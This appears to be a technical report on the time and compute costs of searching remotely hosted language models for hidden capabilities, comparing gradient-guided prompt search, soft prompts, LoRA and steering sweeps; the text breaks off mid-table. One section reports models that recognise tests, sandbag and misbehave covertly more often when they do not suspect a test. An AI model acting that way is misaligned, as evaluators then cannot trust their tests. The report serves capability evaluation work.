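# Latency, throughput and compute cost of optimization-based capability elicitation on remotely hosted models

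## Searching a model for hidden ability, locally and remotely

Capability elicitation means trying to get an AI model to show the most it can do, rather than what it does when simply asked. Suppose a language model solves only four of a hundred timetabling puzzles, but manages each step of such a puzzle when given the steps one at a time. An evaluator might then suspect that the model has the ability and the plain question fails to bring it out. The evaluator could test this by rewording the question by hand, or by running an automated search, in which a program tries thousands of small changes to the prompt or to numbers inside the model, scores each result and keeps the changes that help. If the model then solves eighty new puzzles that were not used in the search, it was wrong to conclude from the first test that the model could not do timetabling. Evaluators most want to avoid this kind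 of error when the ability being tested is dangerous.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the search may have stopped too soon. Speed and cost therefore affect how strong the evidence is, especially when the model is hosted remotely and every trial requires a round trip to someone else's servers.

### What the search works on

A language model handles text as tokens, which are often shorter than a word. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which a model might split into "com", "put" and "ation". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these through many layers of arithmetic. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the intermediate results for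 one input. A single run from input to output is called a forward pass, and it ends with a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

The search also needs a number to push upwards, such as the probability that the model gives to the correct timetable. Once a forward pass has produced that number, a backward pass works back through the layers and calculates how a small change in any input, activation or weight would alter it. These rates of change make up the gradient. If s is the score, x the list of numbers under adjustment, g the gradient and δ a small change, then

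s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + g · δ

and the evaluator can pick a δ that raises s without trying every direction in turn.

How much this helps depends on what the evaluator is adjusting. A soft prompt is a short sequence of trainable input vectors that don't correspond to real words, so the search can follow the gradient in small steps. Swapping one real token for another is a large change, and the formula above holds only for small changes. A gradient-guided prompt search therefore uses the gradient to list promising replacements, then runs forward passes to find out which ones work. A steering sweep needs no gradient once the evaluator has a vector to test. It adds the vector to the model's activations and repeats the run across many layers and strengths.

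An evaluator who sees only outputs can also search, but this can be less efficient. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that some output-only methods in effect estimate the gradient from a great many queries, when a backward pass would compute it exactly. They also grant that other output-only methods, such as evolutionary search and human-written prompts, are competitive on language models. Gradients help less with text than with images, where every pixel can be adjusted by a tiny amount.

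### What an interface permits

What an interface lets an evaluator do is a separate question from how fast it runs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) partly separates the two, with a taxonomy that distinguishes access to the model, information about the model and the time allowed for the evaluation. The time allowed does not determine how much searching can be done, since four weeks on a slow interface may hold fewer search steps than a day on a fast one. For access to the model itself, the taxonomy sets out three depths, in addition to having no access before release.

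| Depth of access | What the evaluator can do, after Charnock and colleagues | Searches this opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or with safety filters off | Trial and error over prompts |
| Grey-box | Also see logits or token probabilities and some activations, and fine-tune (train further) on chosen data | Prompt search guided by probabilities; standard fine-tuning |
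| White-box | View and change activations, obtain gradients, and fine-tune towards a score of the evaluator's own design | Gradient-guided prompt search, soft prompts, steering sweeps |

Papers draw the line between grey-box and white-box access in different places. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, count steering vectors and some gradient analysis as grey-box work. More importantly here, Casper and colleagues reserve "white-box" for evaluators who could copy the weights, and use "de facto white-box" for access that lets an evaluator run any process on the model but not take the weights away. Charnock and colleagues define white-box access by activations, gradients and custom training, and note that a developer can offer these through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another,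 while the weights stay on its own servers. On that definition, an evaluator can have white-box access remotely. The practical problems begin when access is both white-box and remote.

Structured access means letting people use a model without giving them a copy of it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) observes that a trained model is both information, in the form of a file that anyone can copy, and a tool. Publishing the file gives away both, while a cloud interface gives users only the tool and lets the developer withdraw access later. Shevlane was mainly concerned with preventing misuse, with OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 as an early example, but he also suggested that academics might remotely test a private model's internals.

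Bucknall and Trager asked what access outside researchers needed. They proposed a "research API" with logits, fine-tuning, a choice of sampling methods and model versions that remain available after newer ones are released. They left out reading and changing activations because they considered this access too sensitive and the methods that used it too immature. This was reasonable in 2023, since most evaluations then needed little more than repeated sampling.

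*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a service that keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared processors and runs experiments submitted by outside researchers. Researchers write ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks, and add one setting to send the experiment to the remote machines. The code can read and overwrite activations, compute gradients and run whole training loops. The service shows that a remote interface can permit nearly everything a local copy permits. Because anyone may download the weights of these models, it does not show that a company could offer the same access to a secret model without leaking it.

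There is little in the literature about access on how long the work then takes. Casper and colleagues suggest that evaluators working at a developer's own site could have more flexible and efficient access than an API would give, but they report no measurements of this. Tlaie and Farrell also prefer on-site evaluation, but consider it infeasible for now.

### Why evaluators ask for white-box access

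Calls for deeper access have grown because models have become better at recognising tests. Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deception, makes this argument in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently during the test, and it may deliberately underperform on a capability test, which evaluators call sandbagging. More questions of the same kind do not help much if the model recognises those too.

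Apollo's evidence comes from experiments that went beyond sending prompts. In a project with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of the model o3. Removing passages in which the model speculated about being tested raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Reading the reasoning reveals only some test awareness. Anthropic examined the activations of its model Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Apollo therefore asks for access to activations and fine-tuning as a minimum, along with raw reasoning and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a developer steers its own model away from test awareness during internal evaluations, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the equivalent.

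These numbers measure how models behave more than what they can do, and Apollo would itself use the access it argues for. It is plausible that a model that behaves better when it suspects a test would also hide ability when it suspects one, but the o3 experiment does not establish this. The case for examining a model's internals is still strong, because an evaluator who sees only outputs has little means of telling inability from reluctance. Apollo leaves the technical details of the infrastructure to the research community.

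Developers have begun arranging closer access to their models for external evaluators. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. In September Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the company, though Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that the details of access were still unsettled. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Goodfire, which is to analyse model internals, and Apollo, which is to receive training checkpoints and the computing power for independent tests. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive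 had pledged. Working inside the company should give evaluators a more direct route to the model, but they may still have to wait as long for the company's processors.

### Latency, throughput and compute cost

A "fast" service can mean at least two things, low latency or high throughput, and confusing them can badly hurt a search. Latency is the time from sending a request to receiving its result. Throughput is the amount of work, usually measured in tokens, that the whole system completes per second. Compute cost is the amount of computation a job uses, measured in arithmetic operations, tokens processed or processor-hours. A hundred processors running for one hour use as many processor-hours as one processor running for a hundred hours, but the wait is one hour instead of a hundred.

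Two hypothetical services each handle requests of 100 tokens. Service A gathers requests from many users into batches of 1,000 and returns each batch after 10 seconds, so its throughput is 10,000 tokens per second. Service B handles one request at a time and answers in a tenth of a second, so its throughput is 1,000 tokens per second. An evaluator with 1,000 unrelated questions should choose A, because it finishes in 10 seconds and B takes 100 seconds.

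If each of the 1,000 requests depends on the answer to the one before, B still needs 100 seconds. A needs 10,000 seconds, or about two hours and 47 minutes, because each request must go in a separate batch, with 999 requests from other users. A is therefore a hundred times slower than B for this job, despite having ten times the throughput. Optimization produces this kind of work because the program needs the result of each change before it can choose the next.

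### The time formula

A dependent request is one that the evaluator cannot send until the previous result has arrived. Its latency has three parts: the round trip r, spent packing, sending and returning data; the queue wait q, before the server starts on the request; and the computation itself, which takes c / R if the request needs an amount of work c and the server supplies work at a rate R. Adding these up over D dependent requests, with C as the total of all the computation, gives

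total time ≈ D × (r + q) + C / R

R is the rate the evaluator actually obtains, which on a shared machine may be a fraction of what the hardware can deliver. The result is also approximate because r and q vary between requests, so the formula needs their averages, and because R tends to drop when requests are small. If the evaluator splits a step into many parallel requests, the step lasts as long as the slowest one.

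When the evaluator runs the model locally on a dedicated machine, r and q are close to zero, so only C / R remains. A remote service can still be faster, because it may have far more processors than the evaluator and therefore a larger R.

In the formula, the depth of access determines D and C because it limits which methods the evaluator can use. For instance, a search that has to estimate gradients from outputs needs a larger C. The quality of the service determines r, q and R. Limited access or a congested server can each ruin a search on its own, and the two problems need different remedies.

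An example search runs for 500 steps on a model with 70 billion parameters (weights), testing 512 candidate prompts of 100 tokens at each step. This model size is useful for comparing local with remote work because Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues put 70 billion parameters at about the limit of what a laboratory with high-end processors can study before the engineering becomes much harder. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 gigabytes, too much for a single 80-gigabyte processor of the kind they mention.

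At 500 steps, 512 candidates per step and 100 tokens per candidate, the candidates total 25.6 million tokens. The backward passes that propose them add little to C. The evaluator can send the 512 candidates in a step together because they are independent, but each step depends on the one before it, so D is at least 500. If the interface has to return a gradient before the evaluator can choose the candidates, each step needs two requests and D becomes 1,000.

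Some round figures, chosen for the arithmetic and not measured anywhere, show how the terms trade off. Let the evaluator's own machine process 5,000 tokens per second and the remote service 20,000. The local search takes 5,120 seconds, or 85 minutes. The remote computation takes 1,280 seconds, about 21 minutes, plus 500 times whatever r + q turns out to be. At one second per request the remote search finishes in half an hour and wins easily. At one minute per request the waiting alone comes to more than eight hours. The two are level when

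r + q = (C / D) × (1 / R_local − 1 / R_remote)

which here is 7.7 seconds with one request per step, and 3.8 seconds with two.

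## How many model runs each method needs

The search method determines C and D in the time formula, so an evaluator can calculate both before sending any requests. Two methods that need similar amounts of computation can differ a hundredfold in the number of dependent requests, so a method that works well on the evaluator's own machine may take weeks through a slow interface.

### The cost of a pass

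A language model's layers consist mostly of large matrices of weights. In a forward pass, the model multiplies each weight by an input number and adds the product to a running total. These two operations per weight add up to about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters. This estimate leaves out attention, in which the model compares tokens with one another, but attention adds less than 1% for a 100-token prompt on a large model. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, N counts only those weights.

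A backward pass can involve two calculations. In a layer y = Wx, x is the input vector, W is the weight matrix and y is the output vector. The program carries the gradient back to the previous layer by calculating Wᵀg, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to y. This uses every weight once more and takes another 2N operations per token over the whole model. To change the weights, the program must also calculate their gradient, gxᵀ, which has one entry per weight and takes a further 2N operations per token.

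Ordinary training therefore takes 2N operations per token for the forward pass and 4N for the backward pass. In *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?*, Osband (2026) likewise estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. Osband adds that the ratio is higher in practice, because training programs often discard activations to save memory and then recalculate them.

An evaluator who searches over prompts leaves the weights fixed and can skip computing the weight gradient gxᵀ, so the backward pass takes only 2N operations per token. On a model with 70 billion parameters, the forward pass and the backward pass to the inputs each take 140 billion operations per token.

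### Gradient-guided prompt search

This kind of search grew out of attempts to find out what models know. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a model may fail to complete a fact in one wording and succeed in another, so any single prompt gives only a lower bound on its knowledge. They collected and paraphrased wordings automatically and combined the answers, which raised accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank test of facts from 31.1% to 39.6%.

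*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) uses the gradient to write the prompt. It adds the same few "trigger" tokens to every question and improves them one position at a time. At each step, it runs a forward and a backward pass on a batch of examples, then multiplies the resulting gradient by the input vector of every token in the vocabulary to estimate how much each token would help in that position. It then tests the k tokens with the best estimates, using k forward passes, and keeps the one that performs best.

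Shin and colleagues' prompts were mostly nonsense to a human reader, but they scored 43.3% on the same test of facts, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompt. RoBERTa classified the sentiment of film reviews correctly 91.4% of the time with an automatic prompt and 85.2% with a handwritten one. Although the models had at most 355 million parameters, the search over settings for the film reviews took eight processors two days.

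Andy Zou and colleagues built on this in 2023 with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which they used to test safety training. It has since found other uses. For instance, *ADAPT* (2026) describes it as a tool for finding inputs that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a model. If the aim is to raise the probability of a correct timetable, one step of GCG goes as follows:

1. Run the current prompt forwards and backwards, to estimate the effect of putting each token in the vocabulary at each position.
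2. Keep a shortlist of the k most promising tokens for each position.
3. Write B new prompts, each of which changes one random position to a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run all B prompts forwards and score them.
5. Keep the prompt with the best score and return to the first step.

The gradient is useful because one backward pass estimates the effect of every possible single-token swap. A prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 allow ten million of these swaps. The estimates are rough for whole-token swaps, so the program then tests a sample of the swaps with the best estimates.

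Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, ran GCG on mostly harmless targets, including opening sentences from Wikipedia, news headlines and lines from office emails. They searched for 20-token prompts that would make a model reproduce each target exactly, using 1,000 steps with 256 candidates per step, on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the search succeeded for 40% of the Wikipedia sentences, and for 67% when the prompts had 30 tokens. A longer prompt adds tokens to each pass but does not change the number of passes per step.

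Their setting requires 256,000 forward passes at one pass per candidate, the same as the example search's 500 steps of 512 candidates. But it has twice as many steps, so it would involve twice as much waiting through a remote interface.

### The example search in full

The example search tests 256,000 candidates, which total 25.6 million tokens. At 140 billion operations per token, the search takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

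Each step also needs one forward and one backward pass on the current prompt to propose the swaps. Over 500 steps, these passes process 50,000 tokens at 280 billion operations per token, or 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations in total. This is about 0.4% of the total computation, because each step uses two passes to propose swaps and 512 to test them.

A service could reduce this total by storing activations. A language model processes text from left to right, so changing the fiftieth token leaves the activations for the first 49 unchanged, and the service could skip part of most passes. The total could also be much higher, because the example scores each candidate on only one text. Shin and colleagues used batches of examples so that the prompt would work on new ones. With 20 timetabling puzzles per candidate, the search needs 5.12 million forward passes and about 7.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The number of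 dependent requests stays the same, because the evaluator can send the puzzles together.

When the evaluator proposes and tests in separate requests, gradients account for half of the 1,000 dependent requests and half of the waiting time, but only 0.4% of the computation.

The evaluator could avoid the separate gradient request by asking for a gradient along with every candidate's score, so that the winner's is ready for the next step. This cuts the dependent requests to about 500 but doubles the computation, since the server computes 512 gradients per step and only one is used. At the earlier illustrative speed of 20,000 tokens per second, the extra backward passes take 1,280 seconds, or 2.6 seconds for each of the 500 requests saved. This method is therefore faster whenever each request spends longer than 2.6 seconds on the round trip and the queue. It would also return up to 512 times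 as much gradient data, unless the server sent only the winner's.

### Soft prompts

A soft prompt removes the need to test candidates, because the program can follow the gradient directly. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put a block of trainable vectors P in front of each input X and leave the model's weights alone. In the simplest form, each step runs a batch of examples forwards, runs a backward pass as far as P, and then makes the update

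P ← P + η · ∇ log Pr(Y | [P; X])

where Y is the correct answer, ∇ is the gradient with respect to P and η sets the size of the step. Lester and colleagues used a more elaborate update rule, but the order of the work is the same. They ran 30,000 steps with 32 examples in each batch, which makes 960,000 examples forwards and as many backwards.

Every step starts from the P that the previous step produced, so the evaluator must run all 30,000 steps one at a time (D = 30,000). If the soft prompt and the text have 100 tokens each, a step processes only 6,400 tokens, compared with 51,200 candidate tokens in a step of the example search. Many small steps in sequence run well on a local machine, where each can start as soon as the last one ends. They are poorly suited to a network, because the evaluator waits as long for a small request as for a large one.

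A shorter soft prompt means fewer tokens per step, but the steps still have to run in order, which limits how much it helps. Lester and colleagues worked with versions of T5, a family of models from Google, and found that using more than 20 vectors gave only marginal gains. The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, did well with a single vector. The team chose the best checkpoint from each run, so the useful part of a run may have been shorter than 30,000 steps. An evaluator could therefore stop early, but would have to stop very early to match the 1,000 requests of the example search.

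Model size also affects whether soft prompts are a good test of ability. Lester and colleagues found that soft prompts matched full fine-tuning only on the largest model they tested, and *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, likewise reports that they match it at about 10 billion parameters. On a smaller model, a soft prompt's failure may be due more to the method's limits than to a lack of ability in the model.

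### Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter

LoRA makes a small change to the model's weights. The tutorial *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) explains that LoRA expresses this change through "rank decomposition" matrices, which are thin matrices that multiply together to give a full-sized one. An 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix has 67 million entries, but with thin matrices of 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192, training changes only 262,144.

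LoRA training takes about as much compute per token as soft-prompt training. The gradient still has to pass back through the fixed weights, which takes 2N operations per token, but the program computes weight gradients only for the adapter, which adds almost nothing. The forward and backward passes together take about 4N, compared with 6N for training the whole model. LoRA also adds no tokens to the input, whereas a soft prompt of 100 vectors doubles the length of a 100-token text. Here too, each training step depends on the previous one.

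For a remote evaluator, the main difference is who runs the steps. Standard fine-tuning follows a fixed recipe, so the evaluator can upload examples and have the service train the adapter in one request, however many steps it takes. Soft prompts could work the same way if the service supported them. Training towards a score the evaluator designed may still need an exchange at every step if the evaluator's program has to calculate the score.

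### Steering sweeps

A steering sweep requires a vector, which evaluators commonly get by running two contrasting sets of prompts, such as puzzles the model solves and puzzles it fails, and subtracting the average activations of one set from those of the other. A sweep over 20 layers, 10 strengths and 200 tasks then takes 40,000 generations. No generation depends on another's result, so the evaluator can send them all at once.

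The model must produce each token before it can start on the next, so a 100-token answer takes about 100 forward passes in a row. The server runs these passes without sending anything back to the evaluator, so they increase the computation but not the number of dependent requests.

An evaluator can reduce the number of generations in a sweep by splitting it into two rounds. The first tests every second layer and every second strength, which takes 10,000 generations. The second tests the eight settings around the best one, which takes 1,600 more. This cuts the total from 40,000 to 11,600 but raises D from one to two. The saving relies on the effect changing smoothly between neighbouring settings, so the first round could miss a vector that works at only one layer.

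Some vectors take much longer to produce. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes GCG as background. If an evaluator has to run a similar search to get the vector, the sweep afterwards may still take one round of requests, but each step of the search depends on the one before, as in any other search of this kind.

The table compares the four methods on a 70-billion-parameter model, assuming texts of 100 tokens, a soft prompt of 100 vectors and steering answers of 100 tokens. The figures for both the soft prompt and the adapter are based on the 30,000 steps and batches of 32 that Lester and colleagues used.

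| Method | Tokens processed | Operations | Dependent requests | Waiting, at one minute per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example search | 25.65 million | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| Soft prompt | 192 million | 5.4 × 10¹⁹ | 30,000 | 21 days |
| LoRA adapter, evaluator directs each step | 96 million | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ | 30,000 | 21 days |
| Full steering sweep | 8 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1 | 1 minute |

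The adapter's step count is included only for comparison, and a real fine-tuning run may be much shorter. The sweep needs about a third of the computation and a thousandth of the waiting time of the example search.

### Testing fewer candidates

Since GCG spends nearly all its computation on testing candidates, the obvious way to speed it up is to test fewer. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, did this with a second, much smaller "draft" model, usually GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The draft model scores all 512 candidates. Meanwhile the large model scores a random sample of 32, called the probe set. The program compares how the two models rank those 32 and calculates an agreement score α, which is 1 if the rankings match perfectly. It then passes the draft model's favourites to the large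 model, keeping

(1 − α) × B / 8

of them, so that the more the models agree, the fewer candidates the large model has to check.

The average agreement with GPT-2 was 0.45, which leaves about 35 candidates. With the probe set, the large model runs about 67 tests per step instead of 512. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a single processor, this cut the average step from 9.2 seconds to 2.6, a speed-up of 3.5 times. Adding simulated annealing, which brings some randomness into the search, raised the speed-up to 5.6 times. The method also made AutoPrompt 1.8 times faster on film reviews, but accuracy fell from 91.4% to 90.6%.

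Probe sampling reduces the total number of passes but adds a dependent request to each step. The large model cannot start on the favourites until the program has the probe results, which determine how many favourites there will be. Each step therefore needs three requests, for the gradient, the probe set and the favourites, so the example search has 1,500 dependent requests instead of 1,000.

With 67 tests per step, probe sampling cuts the candidate tokens processed in the example search from 25.6 million to about 3.4 million, which saves 1,110 seconds at 20,000 tokens per second. That is 2.2 seconds for each of the 500 extra requests. If the round trip and queue together take more than 2.2 seconds per request, probe sampling makes the search slower, even if the draft model takes no time.

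In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues also tried a version that may suit remote work better. It fixes α in advance, so the number of favourites no longer depends on the probe set. With α fixed at zero, the search succeeded on 81% of their validation cases, compared with 85% for the adaptive version and 66% for ordinary GCG. A remote evaluator could score every candidate on a local draft model and send the best 64 to the large one, which keeps most of the saving and needs no third request. They did not test this over a network, and the success rates come from the adversarial task that GCG was designed for, so they may not carry over to eliciting a skill.

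### Taking more steps instead

More recent work often uses longer chains of small steps. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) try to recover the exact prompt that produced a given output. Their algorithm, SODA, starts with a blend of all possible tokens at each position and uses the gradient to sharpen the blend until a single token stands out. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass on the blend, then another forward pass to check whether the strongest tokens already produce the right output.

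To compare SODA with GCG fairly, Skapars and colleagues gave SODA up to 100,000 steps and GCG as many as would fit into about the same time. On a model with 33 million parameters and random prompts of up to ten tokens, SODA recovered 79.5% of the prompts exactly and GCG recovered 11.8%.

On a local machine, SODA is clearly better for this task. Through an interface with a one-second wait per request, a full SODA run would spend nearly 28 hours waiting, compared with 17 minutes for the 1,000 dependent requests of the example search. On the small model, 1,000 steps of SODA took about 12 seconds, so a one-second wait would be more than 80 times as long as a step. SODA's advantage may also be smaller in elicitation, because an evaluator looking for a hidden skill will accept any prompt that brings it out, while prompt recovery has only one right answer.

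Two methods from 2026 have the same difficulty over a network. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) searches for one token at a time and tests real tokens only once per position, after the continuous search for that position has settled. This saves many tests compared with schemes that convert back to real tokens at every step, but the gradient steps still run in sequence, and each position has to wait for the one before.

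*BayesPO* (2026) goes through the positions of a prompt in random order and applies each successful swap immediately, so later positions start from the updated prompt. With 20 adjustable tokens, one sweep takes at least 20 dependent steps. If the method proposed changes to all the positions together, the score would shift so much that the search would reject most of the proposals. Updating the positions one at a time is therefore part of why the method works, and only a faster interface would shorten the wait.

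### Cheaper gradients

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) estimates the gradient in GCG from a forward pass to reduce the number of backward passes. It leaves the candidate tests unchanged, so it would save at most 0.2% of the operations in the example search.

Skipping backward passes helps more when an evaluator fine-tunes a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Osband's method runs a forward pass on every attempt and scores it by multiplying how much better than expected it did by how unlikely the model was to do it. Only the highest-scoring attempts get a backward pass. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the model learned faster from 3% of the attempts than from all of them, even when the compute for backward passes wasn't counted.

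Faster learning means fewer rounds of training, so Osband's method could cut dependent steps as well as total passes. The evidence comes from networks with about 100,000 parameters or fewer, and Osband counted passes but did not time them. The estimated sixfold saving on MNIST assumes that a backward pass takes four times as much compute as a forward pass.

A search can also save steps by not returning to prompts it has already tried. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used GCG to find texts that get especially high or low scores from a reward model, which is a model trained to rate answers. With sequences of two to five tokens, the original algorithm tended to get stuck in loops, and changes from a later version, Faster-GCG, proved especially important. A step that leads back to an earlier prompt wastes a gradient, a full set of tests and two waits, so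 avoiding it reduces both total and dependent passes. The paper gives no figure for any speed-up, and long prompts may benefit much less.

### Searching without the model

The largest possible reduction in model runs would come from not calling the model during the search. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, do this for very small models by collecting all the samples they need in advance.

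They trained some of their models on strings of zeros and ones from imaginary coins, each with its own bias. A well-trained model of this kind continues a string as if it were working out which coin produced it. To find out which coins the model expects, Baker and colleagues let it generate 5,000 strings of 2,000 tokens with no prompt and recorded the share of ones in each. Suppose a prompt has m tokens and each is a one with probability a. A coin that gives ones with probability p then receives the weight

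W = (a·p + (1 − a)(1 − p))ᵐ

which measures how well the coin fits such a prompt. For six ones in a row, a coin with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.53 and a fair coin gets 0.016. The program adjusts a until the coins with the most weight are those whose continuations suit the evaluator's goal, and then turns a into an actual prompt. All of this is arithmetic on the stored samples.

The method needs one round of independent requests to the remote model, then no more until the final prompt is ready to test. It is the only method here that removes nearly all the waiting from a prompt search. The samples from that round can be reused for any number of goals. They total ten million tokens, which would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations on a 70-billion-parameter model, less than half as many as the example search.

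Results against GCG were mixed. Baker and colleagues also used a second model, trained on strings in which each token depends on the one before. With 50-token prompts, their method came much closer than GCG to most of the target patterns for this model. But when the goal was to make the model produce balanced brackets, GCG scored 0.61 out of 1 and their method about 0.02.

These models have a vocabulary of two tokens, and the experiments look only four tokens ahead. A coin's bias is a single number that the program can find by counting, but nobody has a comparable list of everything a large language model might be imitating. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that real models fit their assumption loosely at best. It is unclear how many samples a 70-billion-parameter model would need, or whether any number would be enough.

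## Network delay and data transfer

Each dependent request includes a round trip, the r in the time formula. Part of r is the same however little data the request carries, and the rest grows with the amount of data. If r₀ is the fixed part, V is the number of bytes that cross the network and B is the bandwidth (the number of bytes the connection can carry per second), then

r ≈ r₀ + V / B

An evaluator can reduce V / B by sending and downloading less data. Reducing the total time spent on r₀ requires fewer requests or a better service.

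### The path of a request

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the whole path for NDIF, the shared service that runs experiments written with their NNsight library:

1. NNsight turns the researcher's code into a list of operations to insert into the model, and packs the list into a text file.
2. The researcher's computer sends the file to NDIF's front-end server, which stores it and places it in a queue.
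3. A routing program passes the file to the machine that holds the model. If the model occupies several processors, each of them receives and unpacks a full copy.
4. The model runs with the inserted operations, and one processor gathers the results and sends them to storage.
5. The service notifies the researcher's computer, which downloads the results and puts them back into the program.

The queue wait q falls in the second step and the computation in the fourth. Everything else belongs to r.

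Distance accounts for some of the fixed delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal needs at least 30 milliseconds to cover 6,000 kilometres. An NDIF request involves at least four one-way trips: the request, the notice that the results are ready, the call to download them and the download. Over 6,000 kilometres, these trips take at least 0.12 seconds in total. Sending small results with the notice would eliminate two of them.

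### Measured delay on NDIF

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed the same activation patching experiment on a local machine with high-end processors and through NDIF. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. In their illustration, the researcher gives a model the prompt "The Louvre is located in the city of" and overwrites one activation with its counterpart from a sentence about the Colosseum, which changes the model's answer from Paris to Rome. The timing tests used one batch of 32 examples from a standard set of sentences.

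The table gives four of the ten models they timed, with all times in seconds. The differences and break-even points are calculated from their figures.

| Model | Local run | Remote run | Difference | Local loading | Remote set-up | Break-even number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 2.7 billion parameters | 0.123 | 0.494 | 0.371 | 1.866 | 0.358 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.333 | 0.998 | 0.665 | 5.991 | 0.518 | 8 |
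| OPT, 66 billion | 1.889 | 2.739 | 0.850 | 23.697 | 0.423 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 1.992 | 2.369 | 0.377 | 43.617 | 0.695 | 114 |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed local and remote runs of eight sizes of OPT, a family of open-weight models. The local run was faster at every size, taking 0.021 seconds against 0.541 for the smallest model and 1.889 against 2.739 for the largest. Remote execution was faster only when the comparison included the time to load the weights, which NDIF had already loaded. By that measure it was faster from 1.3 billion parameters up, taking 1.04 seconds at that size against 1.31 locally. The measurements therefore support the paper's statement that remote execution improves runtime for models with 3 billion parameters or more only when loading time is included.

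Including the loading time makes sense for a researcher who loads a model, runs one experiment and stops. A search loads the model once and then runs it hundreds or thousands of times, so the advantage wears off. The number of runs at which the two are level is

n = (local loading − remote set-up) / (remote run − local run)

For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, NDIF saves 42.9 seconds at the start but loses 0.377 seconds on every run, so it becomes slower overall after about 114 runs. For the 8-billion-parameter version, it becomes slower after about eight runs. The calculation assumes the evaluator has a comparable machine, which many do not.

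A network delay of 0.377 seconds per request adds 377 seconds, or a little over six minutes, to the example search's 1,000 dependent requests. This is modest next to the 21 minutes of remote computation at the earlier illustrative speed. The delay per request is also far below the 3.8 seconds at which the remote search would lose its speed advantage. A 0.377-second delay would add just over three hours to the soft-prompt run's 30,000 requests, and less than a second to a steering sweep done in one round.

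Six minutes is probably towards the low end for a model of this size. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the overhead as roughly constant, and it stayed between 0.29 and 0.56 seconds for OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters. But it was 0.85 seconds for the 66-billion-parameter OPT, more than twice the figure for the slightly larger Llama. At that rate, the overhead would add 14 minutes to the example search and seven hours to the soft-prompt run.

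When the queue is short, the delay is less than one second per request, so probe sampling is worth its extra requests, but requesting a gradient with every candidate is not worth the extra computation.

The fixed delay will matter more if services run the model faster. In the test with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the extra 0.377 seconds made up 16% of the remote run. If the model ran ten times faster and nothing else changed, the delay would make up 65%. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) argue in *OrigaMI* that NNsight and a similar library slow the model down too much for commercial use. Their system reads and changes activations inside vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, and they report up to a hundred times less overhead than existing tools. It supports reads, writes and conditional writes during a forward pass, which would suit a steering sweep but not a search that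 needs gradients.

### How much data each step moves

The activation-patching test returned little data, so its timings mostly reflect the fixed delay. A search can return far more. Its largest transfers usually consist of hidden states, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the hidden state for each token has 8,192 numbers at two bytes each. One layer's hidden states for the 512 candidates therefore come to

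512 × 100 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 839 million bytes

or 839 megabytes (MB). At 60 MB per second, the bandwidth of a later test of NDIF, the download takes 14 seconds.

The next table applies the same calculation to other data that a step of the example search might send or return. It assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 20 adjustable positions in each prompt, a model with 80 layers, four bytes per token ID or candidate score, and two bytes for every other value.

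| Data per step | Size | Time at 60 MB/s | Over 500 steps |
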